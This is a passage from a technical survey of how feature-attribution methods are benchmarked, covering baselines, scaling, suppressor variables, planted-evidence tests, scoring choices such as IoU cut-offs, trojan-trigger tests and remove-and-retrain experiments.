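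A linear effect has the same slope everywhere, which made the gradient fail the correlation test but helps it here. The gradient for a useful feature stays near that feature's coefficient, even in an instance where the feature's value is zero, and the gradient for a useless feature stays near zero. The two sets of gradients do not overlap as long as the errors in the network's slopes are smaller than half the coefficient of the weakest useful feature.

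A contribution does overlap, because it shrinks to nothing as the feature approaches its baseline. Let a useful feature have slope 1 and a useless one a spurious slope $r$ left over from training, and let both features follow independent standard normal distributions. With a baseline of zero, the useless feature gets the larger contribution with probability

$$P\big(|x_1| < r\,|x_2|\big) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

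This is about 6 per cent for $r = 0.1$ and 19 per cent for $r = 0.3$. The gradient never makes the mistake while $r$ is below 1. In a perfect network $r$ would be zero, and contribution methods would fail only when a useful feature exactly equalled its baseline, which is common for binary features coded 0 and 1.

It is hard to call this an error of the attribution. A feature at its baseline contributed nothing to that prediction relative to the baseline, so the method assigns it zero. The answer key lists the features that the rule uses in general, not the ones that contributed to a particular prediction. The gradient matches that key because a linear rule has the same gradient everywhere. It can lose this advantage when the effect has another shape, since a feature that matters has a gradient of zero at the bottom of a U-shaped effect or on a plateau.

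The baseline had almost no effect on the correlation test, but it strongly affects this one. If we move the baseline in the example from 0 to −3, a value that the features almost never take, $x - x'$ is rarely near zero. The contributions then fall roughly in the order of the slopes, and the chance of a wrong order for $r = 0.3$ drops from 19 to about 2 per cent. An implausible baseline can therefore improve a contribution method's score.

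### What scaling does to the rankings

Koenen and Wright also varied how they scaled continuous features and encoded categorical ones, since both affect the quality of explanations. A linear model with two features shows why. Suppose the output is $0.5A + 2B$ and the input is $A = 22$, $B = 4$. In the data, $A$ runs from 10 to 40 with mean 20 and standard deviation 6, while $B$ runs from 0 to 5 with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. An analyst can use the raw values, standardise them (subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation), or rescale each feature to the range from 0 to 1. The model can make the same predictions in all three cases.

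| Scaling | Gradient, $A$ and $B$ | Gradient × input, $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.5, 2 | 11, 8 |
| Standardised | 3, 2 | 1, 6 |
| Range 0 to 1 | 15, 10 | 6, 8 |

Both methods reverse their ranking when the analyst rescales the raw values, and they disagree with each other in every row. Gradient × input changes because scaling moves the zero point. On raw values it compares $A$ with 0, which lies outside the data. On standardised values it compares $A$ with the average, and on the squeezed scale with the minimum. The gradient changes only because the units change, as it did when metres became centimetres in $3a + b$.

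Encoding works in the same way. A binary feature with effect $\beta$, coded as 0 and 1, has a gradient × input score of 0 at one level and $\beta$ at the other. If the codes are −1 and 1 instead, the slope halves and the scores become $-\beta/2$ and $\beta/2$, so the level that looked irrelevant now has a score as large in magnitude as the other's.

### Are different baselines the main cause?

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main reason attribution methods disagree. This is well supported for methods that measure contribution. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to take a single year's temperature map and estimate the global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations of the same climate. They then explained its estimate of 15.4°C for 2022 using two baselines. An all-zero map was used to explain why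 the estimate was not zero, and the tropics and subtropics received most of the credit. The average map for 1850 to 1880, for which the network gave 14.1°C, was used to explain why 2022 was warmer than that period. The credit then moved to land and the mid-latitude oceans, and the Himalayas became very important. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline.

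The plain gradient does not fit this account. As Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, only pure gradients are free of a baseline, because they do not divide up a difference between two outputs. Changing the baseline cannot make the gradient agree with the other methods, and Koenen and Wright do not include it among the methods they list as agreeing. One could rescue the account formally, since in a linear model a contribution relative to a baseline exactly one unit below the input in every feature equals the coefficient. But such a baseline moves with the input, so it no longer represents the absence of anything.

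The simulation's design also favours the baseline account. In a sum of separate effects, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values must agree once they share a single baseline, so little besides the baseline can make them disagree. They can differ when features interact. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero for both features, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each, because neither feature can produce any output alone. Gradient × input gives 1 and 2. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* examines disagreement caused by interactions using functional decomposition, which splits a model into parts that depend on single features and parts that depend on several at once.

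The baseline claim therefore holds for contribution methods on models that are close to additive. The disagreement between the gradient and those methods is about what the scores should measure.

### A climate benchmark with contributions as the answer

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a larger test on the same additive principle. They generated a million synthetic maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are anomalies (departures from the seasonal norm) with the spatial correlations of real observations. Each grid point has its own function, which is made of straight segments with random slopes and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. The response is the sum of the 458 function values. With a baseline of zero, each grid point's contribution is the value of its function.

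A network with six hidden layers explained just over 99 per cent of the variance in the response, compared with 65 per cent for a linear regression. The score for each of 100,000 test maps is the correlation across grid points between the attribution and the true contributions.

| Method | Average correlation with true contributions |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | almost 0 |
| SmoothGrad | almost 0 |
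| Gradient × input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |

This correlation is calculated across the features of one instance, whereas Koenen and Wright's is calculated across instances for one feature. The slopes vary from one grid point to the next, so the gradient fails here for a different reason, which is that its sign can differ from the sign of the true contribution. A positive slope multiplied by a negative anomaly gives a negative contribution, and anomalies are negative about half the time. In one example, the gradient map is positive over the tropical Atlantic, where the true contributions are negative, and the correlation for the whole map is −0.08.

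The gradient fails partly because of the sign. In a simplified version of the benchmark with linear functions, the slope $\beta$ and the anomaly $x$ at a grid point are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between the slope $\beta$ and the contribution $\beta x$ is zero, but the correlation between their absolute values is about 0.62. A tester who ignored the signs would therefore have found the gradient a mediocre guide to contributions instead of a useless one.

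Integrated Gradients would return the contributions exactly if it were applied to the true function, so most of the gap between its correlation of 0.8 and 1 must come from the network. A network can predict almost perfectly and still divide its prediction among the inputs differently from the rule that generated the data. Mamalakis and colleagues anticipated this and said that a correlation of 1 could not be achieved. They concluded that the gradient may suit questions about sensitivity, and did not treat its score as a defect.

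Higgs and colleagues computed a separate ground truth for each kind of method. Their network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from 1963 that is a standard example of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the derivative of the true forecast with respect to the starting state without using the network. This derivative is the ground truth for sensitivity. Multiplying it by the state gives the ground truth for gradient × input, and integrating it along a path from a baseline gives the ground truth for Integrated Gradients.

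Each family scored highest on its own key. The absolute values of the scores and the reference values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 for matched pairs, apart from one variant of LRP, and at 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched pairs. Changing the key moves the plain gradient from the top to the bottom, while the network, the data and the attribution stay the same. This comes as close as any experiment to isolating the choice of question as the cause of the disagreement. Sign mattered here too, since signed scores from the sensitivity group and the gradient × input group were nearly uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), while their absolute values correlated at up to 0.35.

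### Unit tests with built-in answers

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes the training problem by using networks constructed by hand. Each tabular network implements one simple behaviour, like a software unit test, so what it computes is known. The benchmark tests gradient × input but not the plain gradient. All scores below are for the handcrafted networks, and lower is better. They are mean squared errors, except that the redundant-features unit measures the attribution wasted on irrelevant features and the shattered-gradients unit measures stability. The method in the last column estimates Shapley values by sampling orderings of the features.

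| Unit | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Redundant features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interacting features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Conflicting features | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Pertinent negatives | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
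| Shattered gradients | 1.896 | 1.896 | 0.825 |

The weighted sum is a linear model, and its answer key is $w_i x_i$, whereas *OpenXAI* uses $w_i$ for a model with the same kind of weighted sum. The plain gradient would therefore be wrong for every feature with a nonzero weight and a value other than 1. It would be exactly right on the redundant-features unit, because those features raise the scores of all classes equally, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged and makes the features' gradients zero.

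The conflicting-features unit pairs each continuous feature with a switch that can cancel its effect. The key assigns the continuous feature its full effect and the switch the negative of that amount. Lee and colleagues explain that a cancellation pushes the gradient inside the network to zero, so gradient methods score both features zero. This is a real limitation of the gradient, because a zero score hides two large effects that offset each other. The errors of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were smaller on trained networks (0.108 and 0.060), perhaps because training spreads the conflict over many neurons.

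In the interacting-features unit, a binary feature determines which of two weights applies to a continuous one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling both use a baseline of zero but still disagree, as they can when features interact. Integrated Gradients scores perfectly because the key removes the continuous feature first, which leaves nothing for the binary feature to influence, so the continuous feature gets all the credit. In the conflicting-features unit, the key removes the binary feature first. If Lee and colleagues had used that order here too, the binary feature would have received credit for the change of weight, and Integrated Gradients would not have scored perfectly.

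The unit on pertinent negatives concerns features whose absence is meaningful. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, and say that a good method should give such a value a nonzero score. Yet their ground-truth score is the change in output when a feature is set to zero, which is zero for a feature that is already zero. Gradient × input also returns zero there, so its large error of 11.899 must come from instances where the feature equals 1, not from the meaningful zeros that the unit is described as testing. The local slope at 1 evidently misses a jump in output between 1 and 0, which Integrated Gradients picks up along its path.

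The logical units expose the same weakness because their output jumps between true and false. Lee and colleagues say gradient × input performs poorly because the gradient describes only the model's local behavior. That weakness would also affect the plain gradient, whichever ground truth is used.

### Direction and importance in a language model

All these tests compare attributions with an answer derived from a formula. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared them with the results of interventions on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They obtained 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many mostly inactive features. They then trained a linear probe, a logistic regression, to classify film reviews as positive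 or negative from these features. Finally, they increased one feature at a time by a small amount and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

The probe's weights are the plain gradient of its log-odds. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × (input − baseline) give the same result for a linear probe, so they share one entry in the table, which gives rank correlations over 116 features.

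| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP and its equivalents | 0.256 | −0.054 |

Importance compares the absolute values of the score and the change in GPT-2. Direction compares their signed values. The values 0.410 and 0.256 remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the other two are not significant.

It is tempting to read this as a division of labour, in which gradients tell the direction of an effect and contributions tell its size. The definitions do not support that reading. The SHAP entry is an average over sentences:

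$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean activation of feature $j$ in 2,000 held-out sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 training sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection. The difference between their means is therefore mostly sampling error, and it is about as likely to be negative as positive. Even if every weight had the right sign, $\Phi_j$ would have the wrong one about half the time, and a directional correlation near zero is what one should expect.

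The importance result may also have little to do with contributions. The sampling error tends to be larger for features whose activation varies more, and Xie and Al-Moubayed made the intervention larger for features with stronger typical activation. Both quantities would then grow with the scale of the feature, which could produce a correlation of 0.256 on its own. The probe weights contain no information about this scale.

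Scoring each sentence separately avoids this averaging. When Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted active features one at a time, the directional correlation was 0.144 for sentence-level SHAP scores and −0.311 for averaged scores. They too conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

The probe weights' advantage on direction is more credible, because adding a fixed amount to a feature tests sensitivity, which is what a weight measures. It held up reasonably well when the intervention covered every word of the sentence instead of only the last (0.356), and it averaged 0.320 over ten random samples of 20 features, although no individual result in those samples remained significant after correction. However, the weights describe the probe, while the intervention acts on GPT-2, so a correlation well below 1 could mean that the gradient misestimates a feature's effect, or only that the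 probe is an imperfect stand-in for GPT-2.

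## Planted evidence: when the known answer may not be the model's

In tests with planted answers, as in the GPT-2 experiment, a poor score may not mean that the attribution is wrong. The tester writes a rule into the data, trains a model on them, and uses the rule's features as the answer key. The model may have learned a different rule, in which case an attribution can describe the model correctly and still fail. A mismatch can also occur when the model has made no mistake, as in a two-coefficient model that predicts its target perfectly.

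### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Let the target $z$ be either −1 or 1, and let $d$ be noise that has nothing to do with it. One input records the sum of the two, $x_1 = z + d$, and the other records only the noise, $x_2 = d$. A model that sees only $x_1$ makes mistakes when the noise is large, and a model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than guess. With both inputs, subtraction recovers the target exactly:

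$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the two features get scores of equal magnitude, although $x_2$ on its own provides no information about the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it cancels noise in another feature. The mismatch would be worse if the second input contained the noise at half strength. The best model would then be $x_1 - 2x_2$, and $x_2$ would have the gradient of larger magnitude.

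Switching to contributions does not help. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give $(z + d, -d)$. For $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the scores are 4 and −3. They correctly add up to the output of 1, but most of their magnitude comes from the noise $d$, which cancels when the scores are added.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker indicates a disease, and the marker's normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

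*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a slightly more general version of the example, where the two inputs have correlated Gaussian noise. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does pixel flipping, a removal test that the paper approximates by setting a feature's weight to zero and measuring the rise in squared error. In the simple example, removing $x_2$ leaves the model with $z + d$, and its error rises from zero to the variance of $d$. A removal test would therefore support the gradient's nonzero score for $x_2$, even though the answer key lists only $x_1$.

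Pattern and FIRM are two of the methods that give the suppressor zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, $x_1$ has covariance 1 with $z$ and $x_2$ has covariance 0, so the scores are $(1, 0)$. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the value of a feature, and knowing $d$ does not change the average of $z$. Both methods can tell a suppressor from an informative feature because they use the distribution of the data as well as the model.

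In the 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues tested this on images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image was the sum of a signal pattern multiplied by the class label, a distractor pattern multiplied by a random number, and correlated noise. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners and the distractor the upper left and upper right, so anything highlighted on the right was a false positive. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at the highest strength. They scored attributions by the probability that a pixel with signal outranks a pixel without it, ignoring the attributions' signs.

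Pattern and FIRM came close to a perfect score at the highest signal strength. So did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two neural-network methods that also estimate patterns from the data. LIME levelled off at about 0.6 (chance is 0.5). The gradient put substantial scores on the upper right corner, but it still came third among the methods that explain single predictions of the neural network, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution and ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One LRP variant reduces to gradient × input in a one-layer linear network, so a contribution method did worse than the gradient on an answer key that suits neither method, probably because contributions also vary with the noise in each image.

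### Is the gradient wrong about the noise?

Wilming and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "important". A feature can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to the target. In a linear model, the features that influence the decision are those with nonzero coefficients, and the gradient identifies them without error. Wilming and colleagues nevertheless make the second sense a minimum requirement for any explanation, because they believe that people told a feature is important will assume it is related to the target, as the clinician in their example does.

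The case for the gradient is that the model does respond to $x_2$. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to the second reading, the output falls by 1. An engineer who wants to know what a broken sensor would do needs the score of −1, because a score of zero would hide that effect. Wilming and colleagues nearly concede this when they discuss *OpenXAI*. In their view, it mainly tests how well methods reveal a model's internal mechanics, which is useful for debugging, and tests less how well those methods can produce knowledge of real-world effects.

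Their requirement also has an awkward feature as a test of explanations, which is that the answer depends on the data alone. When a model predicts perfectly, Pattern is simply the covariance of each feature with the target, and anyone can compute that without having the model. A method that never looked at the model could get full marks. The suppressor experiments are good evidence that gradients mislead people who want to learn about the disease. They are not evidence that gradients misdescribe the classifier. (The proof in *OpenXAI* that the most accurate model relies on the planted features avoids the problem by assuming independent features, which rules suppressors out.)

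### When a trained model finds another route

A trained deep network has no coefficients that show which features it uses, and Faber and colleagues objected that it may rely on other features that correlate with the planted ones. A faithful attribution would then credit those other features and receive a lower score.

Much of this argument concerned graph neural networks, which classify nodes or whole graphs from the links between nodes. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak model may base its predictions on something entirely different from the planted evidence, and that some benchmarks have answers so easy that a random node or edge recovers them. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the planted answer was a house-shaped group of nodes, but smaller shapes, a square and a triangle, also led to the correct prediction in nearly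 all cases. An explanation that contained only the square would have scored lower for being incomplete, although the square was enough for the prediction.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had found that a model could classify the images from the background alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should fall only on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data. It was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so an attribution that credited the animal was not a mistake.

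In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report a toy experiment that shows the reverse case, in which a network ignores part of the planted answer. They trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the objects near the edge, but it was right half the time, which is chance, when shown only the central objects. The experiment shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using everything the tester planted, though two training images cannot show how often this happens in practice.

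### Making the other features useless

Zhou and colleagues answer the objection by removing the competing evidence. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then added an artefact (blurring, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark) to every image with the positive label and left the others unchanged. A model that scores well above 50 per cent on new images must therefore be using the artefact.

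The score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the region where the artefact can occur:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}.$$

The region $F$ is the same for images with and without the artefact. A network can also recognise the negative class by the watermark's absence, so an attribution should get credit for highlighting where the watermark would have been.

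Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100 per cent for these networks, but none of the five methods they tested achieved it consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, where a random map would get 40 per cent. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM (a coarse map built from the activity of a late layer) did worse. The version of SHAP they used is also a gradient method. It averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen reference images and multiplies by the difference, much like Integrated Gradients with many baselines.

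In a further test, they kept each original label with probability $r$, which they raised from 0.5 to 1 so that the birds gradually became informative again. A Shapley-value calculation shows that the artefact's share for a near-perfect model should then be at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 per cent at $r = 0.8$. The plain gradient stayed in that range for watermarks, but only on images that contained one, and it did not follow the expected pattern for the other artefacts.

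The design does not fully justify an expected share of 1. Random labels guarantee that the network's accuracy comes from the artefact, but not that the rest of the image has no effect on its output. Suppose the artefact moves the score for a class by 10 and the rest of the image moves it by up to 4 in either direction. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy is perfect, but the score still depends on the bird, and a gradient that reflects this dependence is correct. Even small gradients add up over tens of thousands of pixels. SHAP's average of 69 per cent falls short of the expected share, but it corresponds to an attribution per pixel about 3.3 times as high inside the region as outside, a difference that would be visible to a person.

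Zhou and colleagues also require that attributions not highlight features independent of the label, since relying on them can only harm accuracy. The suppressor $d$ is a counterexample. Their illustration, a white border on randomly selected images, is safer because there is no noise for a random border to cancel.

### Checking the network on every combination

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, instead check what the trained network does. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64-by-64-pixel images with white objects on a black background: the letter A or B, a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. Each object may be absent, which makes twelve combinations. They choose a labeling rule, train a convolutional network on images labeled by that rule, and test the network on new images of every combination the rule covers. If the network is right on all of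 them, its answer changes when the relevant object changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does.

Two of the seven rules are simple and depend on one object ("positive if the large box is present"). The other five are complex and depend on several objects ("if the large box is present, go by the small box; otherwise go by the letter"). Accuracy was perfect on every combination for the simple rules and at least 90 per cent for the complex ones.

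The main score is again a share of attribution, now the share on the relevant object, and the pass mark is one half. On the simple rules, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad fell below the mark on average, while Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT passed. Every method scored lower on the complex rules, where even the best scored only around one half. Irrelevant objects received attribution whenever they were present, even on the simple rules, so a user looking at Integrated Gradients maps could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

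The black background favours the methods that beat the gradient, so the gradient's defeat is less clear than it looks. Black pixels always score zero under gradient × input, and under Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, so all the attribution from these methods falls on the white objects. The plain gradient isn't restricted in this way. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so to pass, the gradient would have to be on average 40 times as large inside the box as outside. It might also be right for the gradient to be nonzero on black pixels, since objects can appear anywhere and a pixel that turned white could be the start of one.

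Further results qualify this defence. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score fell far below the mark, even for simple rules, as one would expect if the black background had been helping. But they also took as many of each map's top pixels as the relevant object contains and measured their overlap with the object. Faint attribution across the background doesn't lower this score, yet the gradient still did poorly because its largest values were often outside the object's outline. Training the network to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to fool it, improved the gradient's score on simple rules, so part of the problem is how ordinary networks respond to tiny changes.

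### Building the network by hand

AttributionLab, like *XAI-Units*, avoids training. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a convolutional network by hand so that it counts the pixels of several predetermined colours and reports the most frequent colour. Each pixel of the winning colour counts +1, each pixel of a competing colour −1 and each background pixel 0. These values are an answer key for contributions, because they describe what each pixel adds compared with leaving it as background.

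The score is again F1, adapted to continuous maps, and the pass mark is 0.5. The background in these images is a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was this grey and failed when its baseline was black, the usual default, though the two shades look almost the same to a person. Background pixels must score zero when they match the baseline, but they differ from black by 20, and the path between the two passes through colours to which the network reacts erratically by design. DeepSHAP passed when the score ignored signs but failed when positive and negative pixels were scored separately, because it found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

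The plain gradient was not among the methods tested, and this network would have been an odd choice for testing it. The network recognises a colour value $N$ with a function that rises from 0 at $N - 1$ to 1 at $N$ and falls back to 0 at $N + 1$. Every counted pixel sits exactly on such a peak, where a small change in either direction lowers the count and the derivative does not exist. Deep-learning software would still return a value, normally the rising slope, which would be the same for every pixel of that colour and zero for the background. The gradient of a colour's count could therefore match the answer key perfectly because of a programming convention. We know what a hand-built network computes, but it can compute it in a way that a trained network would be unlikely to learn.

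### How the scoring changes the ranking

Even when the answer is undisputed, the tester has to reduce a map of continuous scores to a single grade. A common choice is intersection over union (IoU). The tester selects the pixels that score above a cut-off, then divides the number of pixels in both the selection and the answer by the number in either.

A small example shows how much the details matter. An image has ten pixels, four of which form the object. Map P gives one object pixel a value of 1, the other three 0.4 each, and the six pixels outside the object 0.1 each. Map Q gives all four object pixels 1, two pixels outside the object 0.8 each, and the remaining four 0.

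| Score | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, cut-off 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| IoU, cut-off 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| IoU of the four highest pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of attribution on the object | 0.79 | 0.71 |

P wins at the lower cut-off because it separates the object cleanly, and loses at the higher one because only one of its pixels is bright. Normalisation has a similar effect. If P's brightest pixel were twice as bright, dividing by the maximum would reduce the other object pixels to 0.2. The IoU at a cut-off of 0.3 would then drop from 1.00 to 0.25, even though the share of attribution on the object would rise to 0.84.

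Selecting a fixed number of top pixels avoids the normalisation problem but discards information. Kim and colleagues give the example of a map with a score of 1 on the relevant object and 0.8 on an irrelevant one. If the tester selects as many pixels as the relevant object has, the overlap is perfect and the irrelevant object goes unnoticed. The two objects' shares of the attribution, 75 and 24 per cent, reveal the error.

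Evaluators also have to decide whether to keep the signs of the attribution scores. In AttributionLab, DeepSHAP failed with signed scores but passed with absolute values. Keeping the signs can also distort the result, depending on the normalisation. Zhang and colleagues divide positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. If a map has strong positive scores and a single negative score of −0.01, that score becomes −1 and counts as heavily as the strongest positive pixel.

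In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) measured the effect of the cut-off on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions. The model, a ResNet-18 network, separates melanomas from other lesions. The known answer for each of the 500 test images was the outline of the lesion. Five of the seven methods build on Integrated Gradients, including XRAI, which adds up its scores over whole regions of the image.

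| Method | IoU, cut-off 0.3 | IoU, cut-off 0.5 | IoU, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Standard Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

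Rankings do reverse across the three cut-offs. LIME moves from fourth place to second and then to first, because its IoU stays the same while the other methods' scores fall. Its maps were probably all-or-nothing before Aksoy applied any cut-off. Standard Integrated Gradients comes last at every cut-off, although its score relative to a threshold-free measure changes by 236 percentage points between the lowest and the highest. The paper's claim that the cut-off alone can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points is based on this change in score.

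The threshold-free measure is the area under the IoU curve for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. It avoids the need to pick one cut-off but still depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score would change the area without changing the order of the pixels. The measure Wilming and colleagues used for their small images depends only on that order, so it avoids both problems. Aksoy's comparison also lacks a trivial baseline. The reported lesion sizes imply that lesions cover at least 8 per cent of the average test image, so a map that highlighted the entire photograph would have an average IoU of at least 0.08 at every cut-off. Standard Integrated Gradients scores below 0.08 at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7.

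This would matter little if the network were known to use the outlined area, but the experiment does not establish that. The network could use the surrounding skin, or one edge of the lesion, and a faithful map would then have a low IoU for the reason Faber and colleagues gave. Aksoy found that a low overlap score at a single cut-off is weak evidence against any method whose scores vary widely from pixel to pixel. This applies to the plain gradient, although Aksoy did not test it.

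### A hidden trigger and a blank map

Casper and colleagues (2023) did include trivial baselines, in a test based on trojans. A trojan is a hidden response trained into a network so that it gives a chosen label whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. The person who planted the trojan knows where the trigger is and that it causes the label, so the trigger's outline can serve as the answer key, with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library and measured the average absolute difference between each attribution map and the key. They scored two baselines the same way: a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, and a blank map of zeros.

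Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but every gradient-based method lost to the blank map almost every time. The only method that didn't was occlusion, which covers one patch of the image after another and records how the output changes.

Losing to an empty picture sounds damning, but the arithmetic makes it less so. The blank map's only error is a difference of 1 on each trigger pixel. A score $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1 on a trigger pixel reduces that error by $\phi_i$, and any score elsewhere adds its absolute value. A map with such scores therefore beats the blank map only if

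$$\sum_{i \in \text{trigger}} \phi_i > \sum_{i \notin \text{trigger}} |\phi_i|.$$

More than half of the total attribution must lie on the trigger, the same pass mark as in SMERF. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, its pixels must score on average more than 49 times as high as the rest. A map in which the trigger was ten times as bright as its surroundings would lead most people straight to it but would still fail. A map with one bright pixel on the trigger and nothing else would pass. The test therefore requires a method to find very little of the trigger, but it heavily penalizes faint scores elsewhere, which plain gradients of deep networks tend to produce in large numbers. Occlusion has a further advantage on this test, because covering the trigger with a patch undoes the change the tester made.

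## Deleting pixels: how removal tests rank the gradient

Ordinary photographs have no planted evidence for an explanation to find, so researchers usually grade explanations of image classifiers by deleting pixels and recording how the output changes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a network may fail on the altered images only because they look nothing like the images it was trained on. Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new network on the altered images. The plain gradient did worse than random removal on this test, but later work has made that result much harder to interpret.

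### Remove and retrain

ROAR uses a trained network, here a ResNet-50, to compute an attribution for every training and test image. It replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels, where a good ranking should preserve accuracy. They trained five networks for each of 540 altered datasets, made from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

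Two of the methods are relatives of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient at each noisy copy of the input before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. They are nearly the same method when the average gradient is small, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j G_{ij}^2 = \mathrm{Var}_j(G_{ij}) + \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j G_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the partial derivative for pixel $i$ at noisy copy $j$.

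The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining. Without any removal it was 76.68 on ImageNet and 66.65 on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
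| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

In the removal columns, lower accuracy is better. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both did worse than random removal, while the squared and variance forms did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worst on Birdsnap, where removing 90 per cent of the pixels lowered accuracy by less than two points. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the basic methods were no better than guessing.

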